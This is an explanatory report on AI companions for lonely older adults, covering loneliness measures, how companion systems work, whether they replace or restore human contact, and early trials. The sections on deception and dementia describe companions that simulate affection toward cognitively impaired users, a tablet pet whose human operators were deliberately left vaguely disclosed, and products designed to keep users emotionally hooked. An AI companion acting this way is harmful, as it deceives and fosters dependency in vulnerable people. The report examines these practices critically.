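# AI companions for older adults: effects on human contact, digital exclusion and the route to human care

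## Loneliness in later life and the kinds of AI companion

An AI companion is a computer system that holds social conversation with a person over time. It may be a robot, a telephone caller, a smart speaker or a chatbot. Governments, care services and companies now offer such systems to older people, partly in the hope of relieving loneliness. Researchers disagree about how well the systems relieve loneliness, and about whether they replace human company or lead to more of it. Much of that disagreement arises because researchers define and measure loneliness differently and have different devices in mind.

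### Loneliness and social isolation

The World Health Organization's (WHO's) *Strengthening social connection through age-friendly cities and communities* (2026) defines loneliness as a negative emotional state that arises from a gap between the connection people want and the connection they have. It defines social isolation as having few roles, relationships and interactions with others, however the person feels about it.

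Isolation and loneliness can occur separately. For example, a man in his seventies who lives alone, sees his sister at Christmas, spends his days repairing clocks and would not change anything is isolated but not lonely. His neighbour, a woman of similar age, lives with her husband and has children who visit every Sunday, but she is lonely because her husband has dementia and she has nobody to confide in.

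Surveys find many people who are lonely despite having company, and many who are alone but not lonely. Chamberlain, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *Single-item versus scale*, compared two measures of loneliness in 43,235 middle-aged and older Canadians. Both measures classed 5,848 of them as lonely. Of these, 39% were married or living with a partner, and 41% had recently seen people from at least four of five groups (children, siblings, other relatives, close friends and neighbours). Among the 28,998 whom neither measure classed as lonely, 17% lived alone and 6% had recently seen people from one group at most. The contact measure is crude, since a single meeting with a neighbour in six months counted as contact. In a British study that Bennett (2026) describes in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, only around 9% of the roughly 4,500 people who were isolated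 or lonely were both.

The distinction matters when choosing a companion. The clock repairer is not lonely, but if he falls in the kitchen nobody will notice for days, so a daily telephone call might help him. His neighbour has plenty of people who would notice a fall but nobody who understands her, and it is much less obvious that a machine can provide that understanding.

### How common they are, and what goes with them

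WHO estimates that 12% of people aged 60 and over worldwide are lonely, the lowest rate of any age group, compared with 21% of teenagers. It warns that the figure for older people may be too low, because stigma and cultural norms discourage people from admitting they are lonely. It has no separate global estimate for people over 80, who may be the most vulnerable. WHO also estimates that 25–34% of older people are socially isolated, though no global survey of isolation exists.

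National surveys give much higher figures. In the United States, *Loneliness is on the Rise, Affecting 4 in 10 Older Adults* (2025), from AARP, a membership organisation for people over 50, found that 35% of people aged 60 and over were lonely, compared with 46% of those aged 45 to 59. *Loneliness and isolation*, from the University of Michigan's National Poll on Healthy Aging, reports that 33% of people aged 50 to 80 felt lonely some of the time or often in 2024, almost the same as in 2018. The figure had reached 42% during the pandemic, according to HealthDay's *1 in 3 Older Americans Say They Feel Lonely, Poll Finds*. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* (Bergsträsser, Schmahl and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 20–34% across China, Europe and the United States.

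The choice of question probably explains a good part of the gap between 12% and 35%. National wealth does not explain it, since WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) puts loneliness in high-income countries at about 11% across all ages. The Michigan poll counted people who lacked companionship "some of the time", which is a low bar. AARP added up the answers to 20 questions, none of which contains the word "lonely". AARP's *Disconnected* (2026) reports that 33% of the American veterans in the same survey said they felt lonely or isolated always or sometimes, while 38% counted as lonely on the 20 questions. Wording also affects figures for isolation. The Michigan poll asked people whether they *felt* isolated, which is closer to loneliness than to a count of contacts.

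WHO lists higher risks of early death, cardiovascular disease, diabetes, depression, anxiety and cognitive decline among people who are lonely or isolated, and links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year. Some of its wording is causal; in its 2025 announcement, WHO states that loneliness and isolation "increase the risk" of stroke and heart disease. The evidence for an association is strong. Whether loneliness causes the illness is harder to establish, because chronic illness, poor mobility and failing memory can themselves lead to loneliness by keeping people from company, as WHO notes in its own guide. A third factor, such as poverty, may also cause both. In the Canadian data, 33% of the lonely group had four or more chronic conditions, against 16% of the group that was not lonely, but the lonely group was also poorer, with 11% on incomes below $20,000 against 3%. Data from a single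 point in time cannot separate the effects of illness, poverty and loneliness. So evidence that a companion makes people less lonely does not show that it makes them healthier or lengthens their lives.

### How the UCLA scales work

Most studies of companions measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire from the University of California, Los Angeles. Bergsträsser and colleagues reviewed 79 studies of ways to reduce loneliness in older people and found that 55 used some form of the scale, including 32 that used the full 20-item version.

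PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol* sets out the full version. For each of the 20 items, respondents rate how often they have a certain feeling: "never" (1), "rarely" (2), "sometimes" (3) or "always" (4). Eleven items describe a lack, such as feeling left out, and the scorer adds these ratings to the total unchanged. The other nine describe company, such as feeling close to people, and the scorer subtracts each of these ratings from 5 before adding it, so "always" adds 1 point and "never" adds 4. Totals run from 20 to 80, and a higher total means more loneliness.

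The answer sheet below belongs to an invented respondent, Mrs Hall, a 79-year-old widow whose daughter lives two hours away. The wording of the items is shortened.

| Item | Feeling | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In tune with others (reversed) | Sometimes (3) | 2 |
| 2 | Lacking companionship | Sometimes (3) | 3 |
| 3 | Nobody to turn to | Rarely (2) | 2 |
| 4 | Alone | Always (4) | 4 |
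| 5 | Belonging to a circle of friends (reversed) | Rarely (2) | 3 |
| 6 | Much in common with others (reversed) | Sometimes (3) | 2 |
| 7 | No longer close to anyone | Rarely (2) | 2 |
| 8 | Interests not shared | Sometimes (3) | 3 |
| 9 | Outgoing (reversed) | Sometimes (3) | 2 |
| 10 | Close to people (reversed) | Sometimes (3) | 2 |
| 11 | Left out | Sometimes (3) | 3 |
| 12 | Relationships lack meaning | Rarely (2) | 2 |
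| 13 | Not really known by anyone | Rarely (2) | 2 |
| 14 | Isolated | Sometimes (3) | 3 |
| 15 | Can find company at will (reversed) | Rarely (2) | 3 |
| 16 | Understood (reversed) | Sometimes (3) | 2 |
| 17 | Shy | Rarely (2) | 2 |
| 18 | People around, but not with her | Sometimes (3) | 3 |
| 19 | Has people to talk to (reversed) | Sometimes (3) | 2 |
| 20 | Has people to turn to (reversed) | Always (4) | 1 |
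| | **Total** | | **48** |

AARP counts anyone with 44 points or more as lonely, which includes Mrs Hall. If an AI companion led her to answer "rarely" instead of "sometimes" to five of the questions about a lack, her total would fall to 43 and AARP would no longer count her as lonely. An average fall of two points in a trial amounts to two of the 20 answers each changing by one step.

The questionnaire gives consistent results. Russell's *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) reports that answers to the 20 items are highly consistent with one another (a coefficient alpha of 0.89 to 0.94, where 1 is the maximum) and that people's scores a year apart correlate at 0.73. Its weakness in research on companions is that people rate themselves. Someone who has just received a free robot knows it, and may report less loneliness out of gratitude or hope. Largely for this reason, Bergsträsser and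 colleagues rated all 24 randomized trials in their review at high risk of bias.

Large surveys often use only three of the questions: how often the person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated. "Hardly ever or never" scores 1, "some of the time" 2 and "often" 3, so totals range from 3 to 9. Many publications call this the UCLA three-item scale, but its official name is the Three-Item Loneliness Scale, as the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) pointed out in a 2025 correction to its *Measuring loneliness* (2018).

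Mrs Hall would answer "some of the time" to all three questions and score 6, but sources disagree on whether that score makes her lonely. Chamberlain and colleagues treat 6 as the start of severe loneliness. According to *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression*, the most frequent cut-offs are scores above 4 and scores above 6, so she is lonely by the first but not the second. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Loneliness harmonised standard* states that there is no accepted level, and suggests following average scores over time or comparing groups. A Japanese survey, *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, offered four answers to each question, so its totals run from 3 to 12 and a 6 indicates milder loneliness.

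ONS advises survey designers to ask the three questions first and then ask directly how often the person feels lonely. It also cautions that the questions are for surveys, not for diagnosing individuals. The Canadian comparison supports both pieces of advice. The direct question and the three-item scale gave almost the same rate of loneliness, 24% and 23%, but classified 19% of respondents differently. The direct question alone identified 4,295 people as lonely, and the scale alone identified 4,094. Two studies using different measures can therefore report the same rate while counting partly different people as lonely.

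### Five kinds of companion

Robot pets are the simplest kind of AI companion. Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal, moves and makes sounds when someone strokes it or speaks to it. It is a borderline case for this report because it does not talk, but researchers have studied it with older people for many years. Paro and the talking tabletop devices are both social robots, meaning companions with a physical body.

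ElliQ is the best-known tabletop robot, and its makers designed it for older people. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (Larubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) describes it as a voice-controlled robot that has an interactive screen, talks with its user and adapts its content to them.

In a check-in call, an automated system telephones at a set time and asks about health, meals, sleep and mood. CareCall, from the South Korean technology company Naver, makes such calls to people who live alone. The person needs no new device and only has to pick up the phone, so this is the easiest kind of AI companion for someone who has never used a computer.

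Smart speakers are general household products that some older people use for company. Bennett describes "Richard", a man in his sixties with mild cognitive impairment who had never married and lived alone. Valerie Jones, a communications researcher at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, gave him and 33 other people over 50 an Amazon Echo, the speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa. She asked them to use it for at least half an hour a day, for greetings, jokes, games, meditation or calls. Richard used it to video-call his niece, whom he had not seen for a long time. Participants' loneliness fell slightly over three months, and more among those whose Echo had a screen. It is therefore hard to credit Alexa's conversation alone, since a screen also lets people see their relatives.

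Older people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, including for companionship, although the chatbots were not built for that purpose or that age group. Larubbio and colleagues cite research on older adults using general-purpose assistants for anything from health advice to reminiscence. A chatbot usually waits for the user to start the conversation, and the most common kind requires a phone or computer and some typing. Nobody else learns of the conversation unless the user tells them or the company has built in a way to raise an alarm.

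### One exchange, step by step

Companies design their systems differently, but a typical modern companion works roughly like this. Suppose Mrs Hall has a talking robot on her kitchen table.

The robot starts the conversation. At nine o'clock a timer in its software goes off; other designs use a motion sensor or a calendar entry. The software then sends a written request to a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. The request is for a morning greeting and includes a few stored notes about the user: her name, her sore knee and her daughter Ruth's visit on Saturday. The model returns a sentence that wishes her good morning and asks whether the knee let her sleep. A text-to-speech program turns the sentence into sound, which the robot plays through its loudspeaker.

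Mrs Hall answers that she was awake half the night and has not felt like breakfast. A microphone records her, and speech recognition software converts the recording into text. Older voices can be difficult for this software, and any mistake it makes carries through to the later steps. Some newer systems instead use one model that takes in and produces speech directly.

Next the software assembles a text for the model from the company's standing instructions (be warm, keep it short, give no medical diagnosis), the stored notes, the last few minutes of conversation and Mrs Hall's latest words. The model then generates a reply, one word fragment at a time. The reply might include some sympathy, a suggestion of toast and a question about whether she has told Ruth about the knee. The loudspeaker plays it as it did the greeting.

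The apparent memory comes from the notes. In most designs the model retains nothing about Mrs Hall between one exchange and the next, and it can mention Ruth only because the software has put her name into the text. After the conversation the software, often with a second request to the model, picks out what seems worth keeping ("slept badly", "skipped breakfast") and saves it for later conversations. Fuller notes allow a more personal conversation but also mean that the companion stores more private information, a tension that Larubbio and colleagues find throughout the research on older users.

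Some services also send information to other people. Ruth might receive a weekly summary, or a care worker might get an alert if Mrs Hall mentions chest pain. Who receives the information depends on the service, and a general chatbot may not send it to anyone, however well it talks.

### What language models changed

Older devices worked from scripts, with replies that designers wrote in advance and rules for choosing among them, such as asking where it hurts if the person mentions pain. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, place early robots such as Paro in this rule-based tradition. A scripted talking device handles a question about the weather well. But if Mrs Hall starts to talk about her late husband's allotment, no rule matches, so the device gives a stock phrase or asks her to repeat herself.

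When a man mentions his allotment, a language model can ask what he grew there and return to the subject the next week if the software has saved a note. Zhang and Qin (2026), in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, say these models converse more flexibly and tailor content to the person, including check-ins, reminders, reminiscence and suggestions for seeing other people. The same model can also run behind a robot, a telephone line or a speaker, so the five kinds of companion now differ more in their physical form and their links to other people than in how they converse.

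Designers gave up some control when they replaced scripts with language models. They could read every line of a script before releasing a device, but they can't read in advance everything a language model will produce, and some of it may be false or unsuitable.

Research has not kept pace with the change. Yang and colleagues found nine experiments with older people, published between 2008 and 2024, with a median of 33 participants. Six tested social robots, two tested voice assistants and one tested an animated "digital human". Their search ended in January 2024, little more than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Zhang and Qin, who included studies up to 2026, still judged the evidence on generative AI less mature than that on robots and voice assistants. Many of the available trial results therefore concern machines that could not have held Mrs Hall's conversation about the allotment,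 and may understate or overstate what a newer companion would do for her.

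## Arguments that companions replace human contact, add to it or lead back to it

Three hypotheses describe how a companion that talks with an older person every day could affect that person's contact with other people. The substitution hypothesis is that the companion replaces contact that would otherwise have happened. The complement hypothesis is that it adds company without changing human contact. The bridge hypothesis is that it leads to more contact with people. More than one can hold at once, because a robot may keep one widow away from her lunch club but give another something to talk about there. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Play a Role in Cultivating Social Connections*, Portacolone and Feddoes (2023) draw on four case studies of older Americans living alone. They argue that AI can foster meaningful social connections, but warn that it can also reduce physical ones.

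### Three routes to substitution

The simplest way a companion could replace human contact is by taking up time the user would otherwise spend with other people. It may also reduce the desire for contact, since someone who has chatted all morning may feel less need to ring a friend in the afternoon. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists this second effect, social satiation, among the standard explanations for substitution. Many isolated people, though, have plenty of spare time. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) cites Australian figures showing that older people who live alone spend over 79% of their waking time by themselves. That is more than twelve and a half hours of a 16-hour day, and a companion could fill several of those hours without reducing the time spent with other people.

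An undemanding companion could also make people seem like more effort. A friend may argue, cancel at short notice or want to talk about her own health. After some months with a companion that does none of this, the user may find the friend too much trouble and stop ringing her. Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Issues Raised by the Introduction of Artificial Companions to Older Adults*, think an agreeable companion may appeal to people already distressed by their failing abilities, and so isolate them further. Not all users find their companion agreeable, however. One in their study called his "like a nagging wife", though he kept it when staff offered to take it away.

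De Freitas suggests that users might also withdraw because many companion apps behave as if they had needs of their own. Users may begin to look after the companion and have less care left for people. He thinks older people may be especially vulnerable if they have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after. The idea is untested. If it is right, users who feel responsible for the AI, or guilty about leaving it, should replace more of their human contact than users who get as much comfort from it but do not have those feelings.

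The third route is that other people may visit less because the older person "has company". In *Granny and the robots*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) imagine that a family might excuse itself by saying, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to". They have a similar worry about robots with a camera and screen, which let relatives look in from a distance. A son who can steer such a robot round his mother's flat and see that she is on her feet may be less likely to visit. Portacolone and colleagues report that staff at a health care organisation praised a companion for reassuring users at night, which saved their adult children from being telephoned. The children may have been glad of the sleep, but the companion replaced some of their contact with their parents.

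Researchers who study only the users cannot detect this third route. Suppose they interview Mrs Hall, the invented widow from the previous section, before and after her robot arrives. If they ask only about loneliness, they learn nothing about visits. If they also count her daughter Ruth's visits, they may find that Ruth comes less often, but Mrs Hall may not know whether this is because of the robot or a new job. They would have to ask Ruth, and compare her with the daughters of people who received no companion.

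Cuts by care services are harder still to detect. A council that reduces home help because many of its clients now have companions may reduce it for everyone, including the people in a trial's comparison group. Both groups then lose the same hours, so comparing them does not reveal the cut. The council may also wait until the trial is over. Such cuts would appear in staff rotas and budgets, and they could affect many people. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* cites a report that ageing departments in 21 US states have given out more than 20,000 robot pets.

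### How a companion could add contact or lead to it

The complement hypothesis is that companions add to human contact, without reducing it, by filling hours when an older person would otherwise be alone. Bioethics Today's *Heartstrings and Hardware*, an essay on a cuddly Japanese robot called LOVOT, treats technology that improves human care without replacing it as the most defensible model for elder care. Sparrow and Sparrow accept that such an arrangement would be hard to object to, provided that residents get as much attention from people as before. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on how relatives and managers behave as well as on the device.

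A companion may lead its owner back to human contact by giving them something to talk about with others, carrying messages or video calls, or reminding them of events such as a lunch club. It may also give them enough confidence to approach other people. De Freitas discusses this last possibility as a "secure base", a term from attachment theory for a relationship that makes a person feel safe enough to explore. He considers the evidence for it more tentative than the evidence that companions give comfort.

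Sharkey and Sharkey emphasise conversation most. They cite a study by Wada and Shibata, who filmed care home residents with Paro, the robot seal, and found that the residents interacted more with one another. A 75-year-old woman whom a friend described as taciturn became more cheerful and talkative. In another study, an 84-year-old man who had had a stroke talked much more to his children after he began using AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Sharkey and Sharkey also suggest that a companion could track how much human company its owner has and alert carers when there is very little. The companion could then help carers notice neglect that it may have caused, though somebody would still have to respond.

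### What the robots did in 29 studies

In *Friends from the Future*, Gasteiger and colleagues (2021) sorted the research by the machine's role. They found 29 studies of robots or on-screen characters intended to reduce loneliness in people aged 50 and over. The studies were small, with 632 participants in all and an average of 22 each, and only 11 were experiments.

In 20 studies the machine was a direct companion, which people stroked, talked to or kept beside them while watching television. In 12 it prompted interaction with other people, for example when residents showed it to staff or discussed it with their families. Three studies used a robot for video calls with relatives, and one used a robot that reminded people of social engagements. Seven studies combined two roles and are counted twice.

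By this count, 16 of the 29 studies reported a role that fits the bridge hypothesis. In one of them, participants said that family and friends were more willing to visit when the robot was there. Another attributed the fall in loneliness to the extra conversation between people rather than to the robot's company. But 20 of the 29 studies took place in retirement homes or long-term care, where other residents and staff are already nearby. Only one of the six studies in private homes reported a bridging role, and it was about robot pets. A robot seal in a shared lounge can start a conversation between neighbours, but a person who lives alone has nobody else at home to talk to about it.

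Giving people another way to contact others did not always mean they used it. In one study in private homes, participants made little use of a robot's Skype function because most already had other ways to reach their families.

Gasteiger and colleagues say much less about substitution, partly because they sorted studies by techniques for reducing loneliness, so replacing human contact could appear only as a side effect. They mention one such concern, from a study of people with Alzheimer's disease. A participant who enjoyed doing household chores with her husband thought a robot might take that time away from them. A machine labelled a "direct companion" may add to human contact or replace it. To tell which, researchers would need to count visits and calls, but most of these studies relied on loneliness questionnaires, interviews and observed sessions, which do not count them.

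### Will human care shrink?

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, expect robots to replace human contact in aged care. They distinguish robots that help the same number of staff give better care from robots that let fewer staff care for the same number of residents. They strongly suspect that managers will choose fewer staff, whatever the designers intended, because staff account for 75–80% of operating costs in high-care facilities in Australia.

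Sparrow and Sparrow would worry even about robots that only clean. For many frail people, the cleaner or the person who helps them wash is the only regular visitor, and the conversation can matter more than the cleaning. Telling a cleaner where to put the armchair also gives an older person a little control over her life. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that this feels like control because another person has taken her wish seriously. A robot would move the chair just as well, but it could not give her that recognition.

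Their argument is a forecast based on costs. Few care homes had robots in 2006, so they had no example of a home that brought in robots and then cut staff. The incentive they describe is plausible, but it is strongest for machines that do physical work. A manager who replaced a carer with a device that only talks would still need someone to wash residents. Social visits and check-in calls are easier to cut.

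The bioethicist Nancy Jecker argues in *Sociable Robots for Later Life* (2021) that ageing societies will not have enough human carers, because families are smaller and more women have paid work. Hiring migrant carers has led to exploitation in rich countries and may leave poorer ones short of carers. Without a robot, then, many people would still not have a devoted relative to care for them.

She illustrates the point with Li Wei, an invented 81-year-old widower in Hong Kong. His daughter is his main visitor, but she has come less often since she had her second child, who is disabled and needs intensive support. Most of his old friends rarely go out or have moved into care. He was getting fewer visits before any robot arrived, so a robot that talks with him now provides conversation he was already missing.

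Jecker bases her case for giving Li Wei a sociable robot, or "friendbot", on dignity. She holds that respecting a person's dignity means making reasonable efforts to keep certain central human capabilities above a minimum level. Li Wei's capabilities for affiliation, emotion and play are at risk, along with his health and his chance to live his last years in a way that is meaningful to him. A friendbot could support all of these by talking, joking and playing games with him. If he has no other way to keep them above the minimum, she argues, society should make reasonable efforts to offer him one. The argument applies most clearly to the pandemic. As Jecker notes in *You’ve got a friend in me* (2020), many care homes then shut out all visitors, including family, so a robot in a resident's room could not have displaced a visit.

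Sparrow and Sparrow had already argued against asking older adults whether they would prefer robot carers to no carers, because those are not the only options. They say older people should also be able to choose more expensive human care, fewer hours of human care, or a campaign to change public spending. Li Wei's story illustrates both their point and Jecker's. His daughter stays away because she has a disabled child and too little help, and paid support for her might bring her back to him. Whether a companion is better than nothing for him depends on whether nothing is the only alternative, which is more likely in a care home under lockdown than in a city with money to spend.

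A second reply to Sparrow and Sparrow is that human care is often bad. Sharkey and Sharkey quote a British parliamentary report in which a woman describes finding her husband almost in tears in hospital after he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. A nurse told her not to worry because they would have changed the sheets. *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* argues more generally that robots do not get angry, tired or abusive, so a small loss of human contact may be acceptable in return for better care. In a later paper, Sparrow responds that when human carers fail to show respect, people widely recognise a moral failing. The husband had been wronged, and his wife could complain to someone. But this answer does little for a patient whose complaints change nothing, and he might reasonably prefer a machine that comes when he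 calls.

Sharkey and Sharkey would regulate robots instead of banning them. They point out that no obvious rule limits how long an older person may be left with only a robot for company, or sets a minimum of human contact, and they propose guidelines and eventually laws. A minimum would directly address the danger of robots replacing human contact, because a manager who bought companions could not cut visits below it.

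### Deception

Sparrow and Sparrow have another objection, which would apply even if older people had as many visits as before. They argue that robots cannot care about anyone, and that a person feels loved by a robot because she believes, perhaps unconsciously, that it has feelings it lacks. But most people want to have friends, not just to believe they do. They compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that gives its user a convincing illusion of a better life, which most people would refuse to enter for the same reason. On this view, a robot that makes someone happy through a false belief has not made her better off. Setting out to create that belief treats her as an object to be managed, even if the aim is her happiness.

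Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that the pleasure requires a false belief. Adults cry at films without thinking the actors have died, and an older person may likewise enjoy treating a robot as a pet while knowing what it is. They cite research by Sherry Turkle and colleagues, in which children still regarded two robots as possible friends after researchers had shown them the machinery. This supports their view only partly, because the children also still thought of the robots as "sort of alive", which looks more like a mistake than pretending. Their stronger point is that when the 84-year-old man talked more to his children because of AIBO, the benefit came from the children and required no deception. The deception argument therefore has little force against a companion that leads its user to more human contact.

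Sparrow and Sparrow concede that a robot might amuse people who know what it is. They compare this to an interesting view from a window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for human contact and unlikely to do lasting good. They also wrote that no existing robot could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Language models have since made that claim outdated. De Freitas describes a survey in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to it than to anyone except a close family member. When users are this attached, what they believe about the companion matters more than it did in 2006.

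Jecker, by contrast, denies that the friendship has to be real. She judges the relationship by whether it adds value to Li Wei's life and restores his capabilities, regardless of the robot's inner state or lack of one. She points out that people already value relationships that are not fully mutual, such as those between a child and a pet rat, a child and a parent with delirium, or a carer and an unconscious patient. However, in each of those pairs the one who receives care gets it from someone who really does care, whereas Li Wei would get it from a machine. That may not trouble him if he mainly misses conversation and games, but if he misses mattering to someone, Jecker's examples do not show that a robot can meet that need.

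### People with dementia

The defence that users knowingly play along is weakest for people whose memory and judgement are failing. Portacolone and colleagues studied a commercial companion for people with cognitive impairment, a cartoon dog or cat on a tablet that talks with its owner at any hour and costs about $400 a month. Technicians in Latin America and the Philippines watch through the tablet's camera and type what the animal says, and software turns the words into speech, so the companion is not an AI system in the usual sense.

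One user, a widower and former technologist, named his on-screen dog Pony. He stroked its paws on the screen, and it told him "I love you" and "You are my best friend". He reportedly never learned of the technicians, and his daughter wondered whether she was tricking him. A staff member at an organisation that supplied the tablets said that they "dumb down" the explanation because most participants would not understand it. The developer admitted that the disclosure was slightly vague, partly on purpose.

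Portacolone and colleagues identify three ways an animal companion operated by hidden technicians might deceive its user. The user may not know that people control it, may take programmed affection for real feeling, or may think it is a pet. A companion that runs on a language model has no hidden technician, but it can still tell a confused man that it loves him. Portacolone and colleagues also question their own argument, asking how anyone can be certain that users believe the animal is real, and whether some who are still competent might choose to treat it as if it were.

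Consent is also difficult because a person may agree to a companion and later forget. Medical researchers address this by reminding participants that they are in a study, involving a relative, and stopping when the person no longer understands. Relatives who decide on someone's behalf are supposed to ask what that person would have wanted. Portacolone and colleagues found no equivalent rules for companions, so families may choose a companion for their own peace of mind.

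They recommend that companions for people with cognitive impairment look like robots rather than pets, do not simulate affection, and put users in touch with other people. Following this advice would mean losing some of the pleasure that simulated affection gives. When Pony praised the widower, he turned to his daughter and said, "She thinks I'm real good!" A plain machine that reminded him of appointments would not have deceived him, but it probably would not have prompted that reaction.

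### Who should decide

Refusing a companion to an adult who wants one can be paternalistic, meaning that it overrides their choice for their own good. Jecker's argument from dignity supports this charge, though she does not make it explicitly. If Li Wei understands that the robot is a machine and wants its company, a philosopher's view of true friendship seems a poor reason to deny it to him. Portacolone and colleagues acknowledge that some users, as moral agents, may prefer a companion's company to that of people.

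The charge applies less to Sparrow and Sparrow than their language suggests. They call the use of robots for companionship unethical, but they would leave the decision about care robots to older people. They propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people studies the evidence, questions roboticists and critics, and then votes. They expect the group to reject most of the proposed uses, although they acknowledge that older participants in one nursing home study were enthusiastic about a robot. Such a poll could guide public spending, but it would not settle what Li Wei may have in his own flat, since he might be in the minority.

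A user's preference is also less reliable evidence when the product helps to shape it. Portacolone and colleagues note that companies earn more when people stay emotionally hooked, and that losing a companion they can no longer afford can devastate attached users. So the charge of paternalism is strongest when the user is a competent adult who has few visitors to lose and can stop at any time, and much weaker when a relative has chosen the companion for a person with dementia.

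### What each hypothesis predicts for one widow

Researchers can test the disagreement about human contact by counting hours of contact. Suppose that before her robot arrives, Mrs Hall has nine hours a week. Ruth visits for three hours every Saturday and telephones four times a week for 15 minutes. A council home help comes twice a week, for an hour each time. Mrs Hall spends another hour having coffee with a neighbour and two hours at a lunch club. The table shows invented weekly averages six months after the robot arrives, under each hypothesis.

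| Hours a week | Before | Substitution | Complement | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's visits | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Calls with Ruth | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Home help | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Coffee with neighbour | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Lunch club | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **All human contact** | **9** | **4.5** | **9** | **10.5** |
| Talking with the robot | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three routes appear in the substitution column. Mrs Hall spends less time with people when she cuts her coffee short to get back to the robot's quiz. She goes to the lunch club only every other week because, unlike the robot, people there interrupt her. Ruth, reassured by the robot's weekly summary, comes every second Saturday and rings half as often, and the council drops one of its two visits. In the bridge column, the robot suggests two more calls to Ruth each week, and the neighbour comes round a second time to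 see what it can do.

The complement hypothesis predicts that loneliness will fall if the older person values the robot's company, and stay the same if she doesn't. The bridge hypothesis predicts that loneliness will fall as human contact increases. The substitution hypothesis makes no single prediction, because the result depends on whether the robot makes up for the human contact she has lost.

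Her score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale could fall even in the substitution column, where her human contact has halved. It was 48 before the robot came. She now answers "rarely" instead of "sometimes" when asked whether she lacks companionship, feels isolated or finds that her interests are not shared, and she feels alone "sometimes" instead of "always". These four changes take off a point each. She can find company when she wants it "sometimes" instead of "rarely", and feels understood "always" instead of "sometimes", which takes off two more. With Ruth there less, she has people to turn to "sometimes" instead of "always", which adds a point. Her new total is 43, just below the 44 at which AARP counts a person as lonely.

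Taking the robot away would help separate the hypotheses. If it had only added company, her score should return to about 48. If it had led her back to people, some of the improvement should last for as long as she keeps up the calls and the second coffee. If it had replaced people, she could end up lonelier than before it came, because the council will not automatically restore the home help and Ruth may have made other plans for her Saturdays. Gasteiger and colleagues describe one study in which users reported more loneliness after researchers removed Paro. This could mean that Paro had replaced human contact or that users were grieving for the robot, and researchers would need a record of who visited, and how often, to tell the two apart.

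## Randomized trials with older people

Suppose Mrs Hall's loneliness score drops from 48 to 43 in the three months after she receives an AI companion. The companion may have caused the drop, but so may the arrival of spring, a new hearing aid or the easing of her grief. She may also have signed up in an unusually bad month, in which case her score would probably have dropped anyway. In a randomized trial, researchers use chance to decide who receives a companion. Both groups go through the same spring, and on average new hearing aids and bad months are equally common in each. Researchers can therefore attribute to the companion any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck.

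How much of an effect a randomized trial can attribute to the companion itself depends on what the comparison group receives. A companion usually comes with a technician who sets it up, a researcher who asks how things are going and the pleasure of having something new. If the comparison group gets nothing, the trial can't separate the effects of these extras from the companion's. An active control, which gives the comparison group some other activity or attention, helps to separate them. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomized trials with patients of all ages. They accepted controls such as reading or tablet sessions as long as the robot sessions, switched-off robots and plush toys. A switched-off Paro would show how much of the benefit comes from having something soft to hold. For a talking companion, the most useful control may be the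 same amount of conversation with a person, since a care service could pay for that instead.

Participants in a randomized trial still know whether they have a robot, so gratitude for it can still bias their answers. People in the comparison group who had hoped for a robot may also report more loneliness because they are disappointed.

### Early trials in care homes

In an early trial, Marian Banks and colleagues gave lonely nursing home residents one-to-one visits from either AIBO, a robot dog, or a real dog called Sparky. A third group had no visits. After seven weeks, both visited groups were less lonely than the third, according to Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008), and the researchers found no statistical difference between the two dogs' effects. Some residents and staff were reluctant to interact with AIBO at first, but most got over it (Hitti,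 2008).

The trial does not show that AIBO, the robot dog, was as good as the living dog, because its groups were small. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) lists only 13 people in the AIBO group and 13 in the comparison group. If the living dog's group was the same size, and scores on the 20-item UCLA scale had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 10 points, either dog could have been up to about eight points better than the other without the difference reaching statistical significance. The third group had no visits, so some of the benefit may also have come from having any visitor.

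Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013), in *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot*, made a stricter comparison. They randomly assigned 40 residents of an Auckland care facility to either an hour with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks or the facility's normal activities. Loneliness fell significantly more in the Paro group. Residents also talked to and touched Paro more than the facility's dog, and more of them joined in conversations about Paro than about the dog. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from contact with other residents, as the bridge hypothesis predicts.

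Reviewers combine trials that use different questionnaires by dividing each difference between groups by the standard deviation of the scores. Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019), in *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, did this for the AIBO and Paro trials and found an average reduction in loneliness of 0.51 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, ran from a reduction of 1.24 to an increase of 0.22. This range includes zero, so the combined result is not statistically significant, although each trial had reported a significant reduction. That can happen when two small trials find effects of different sizes.

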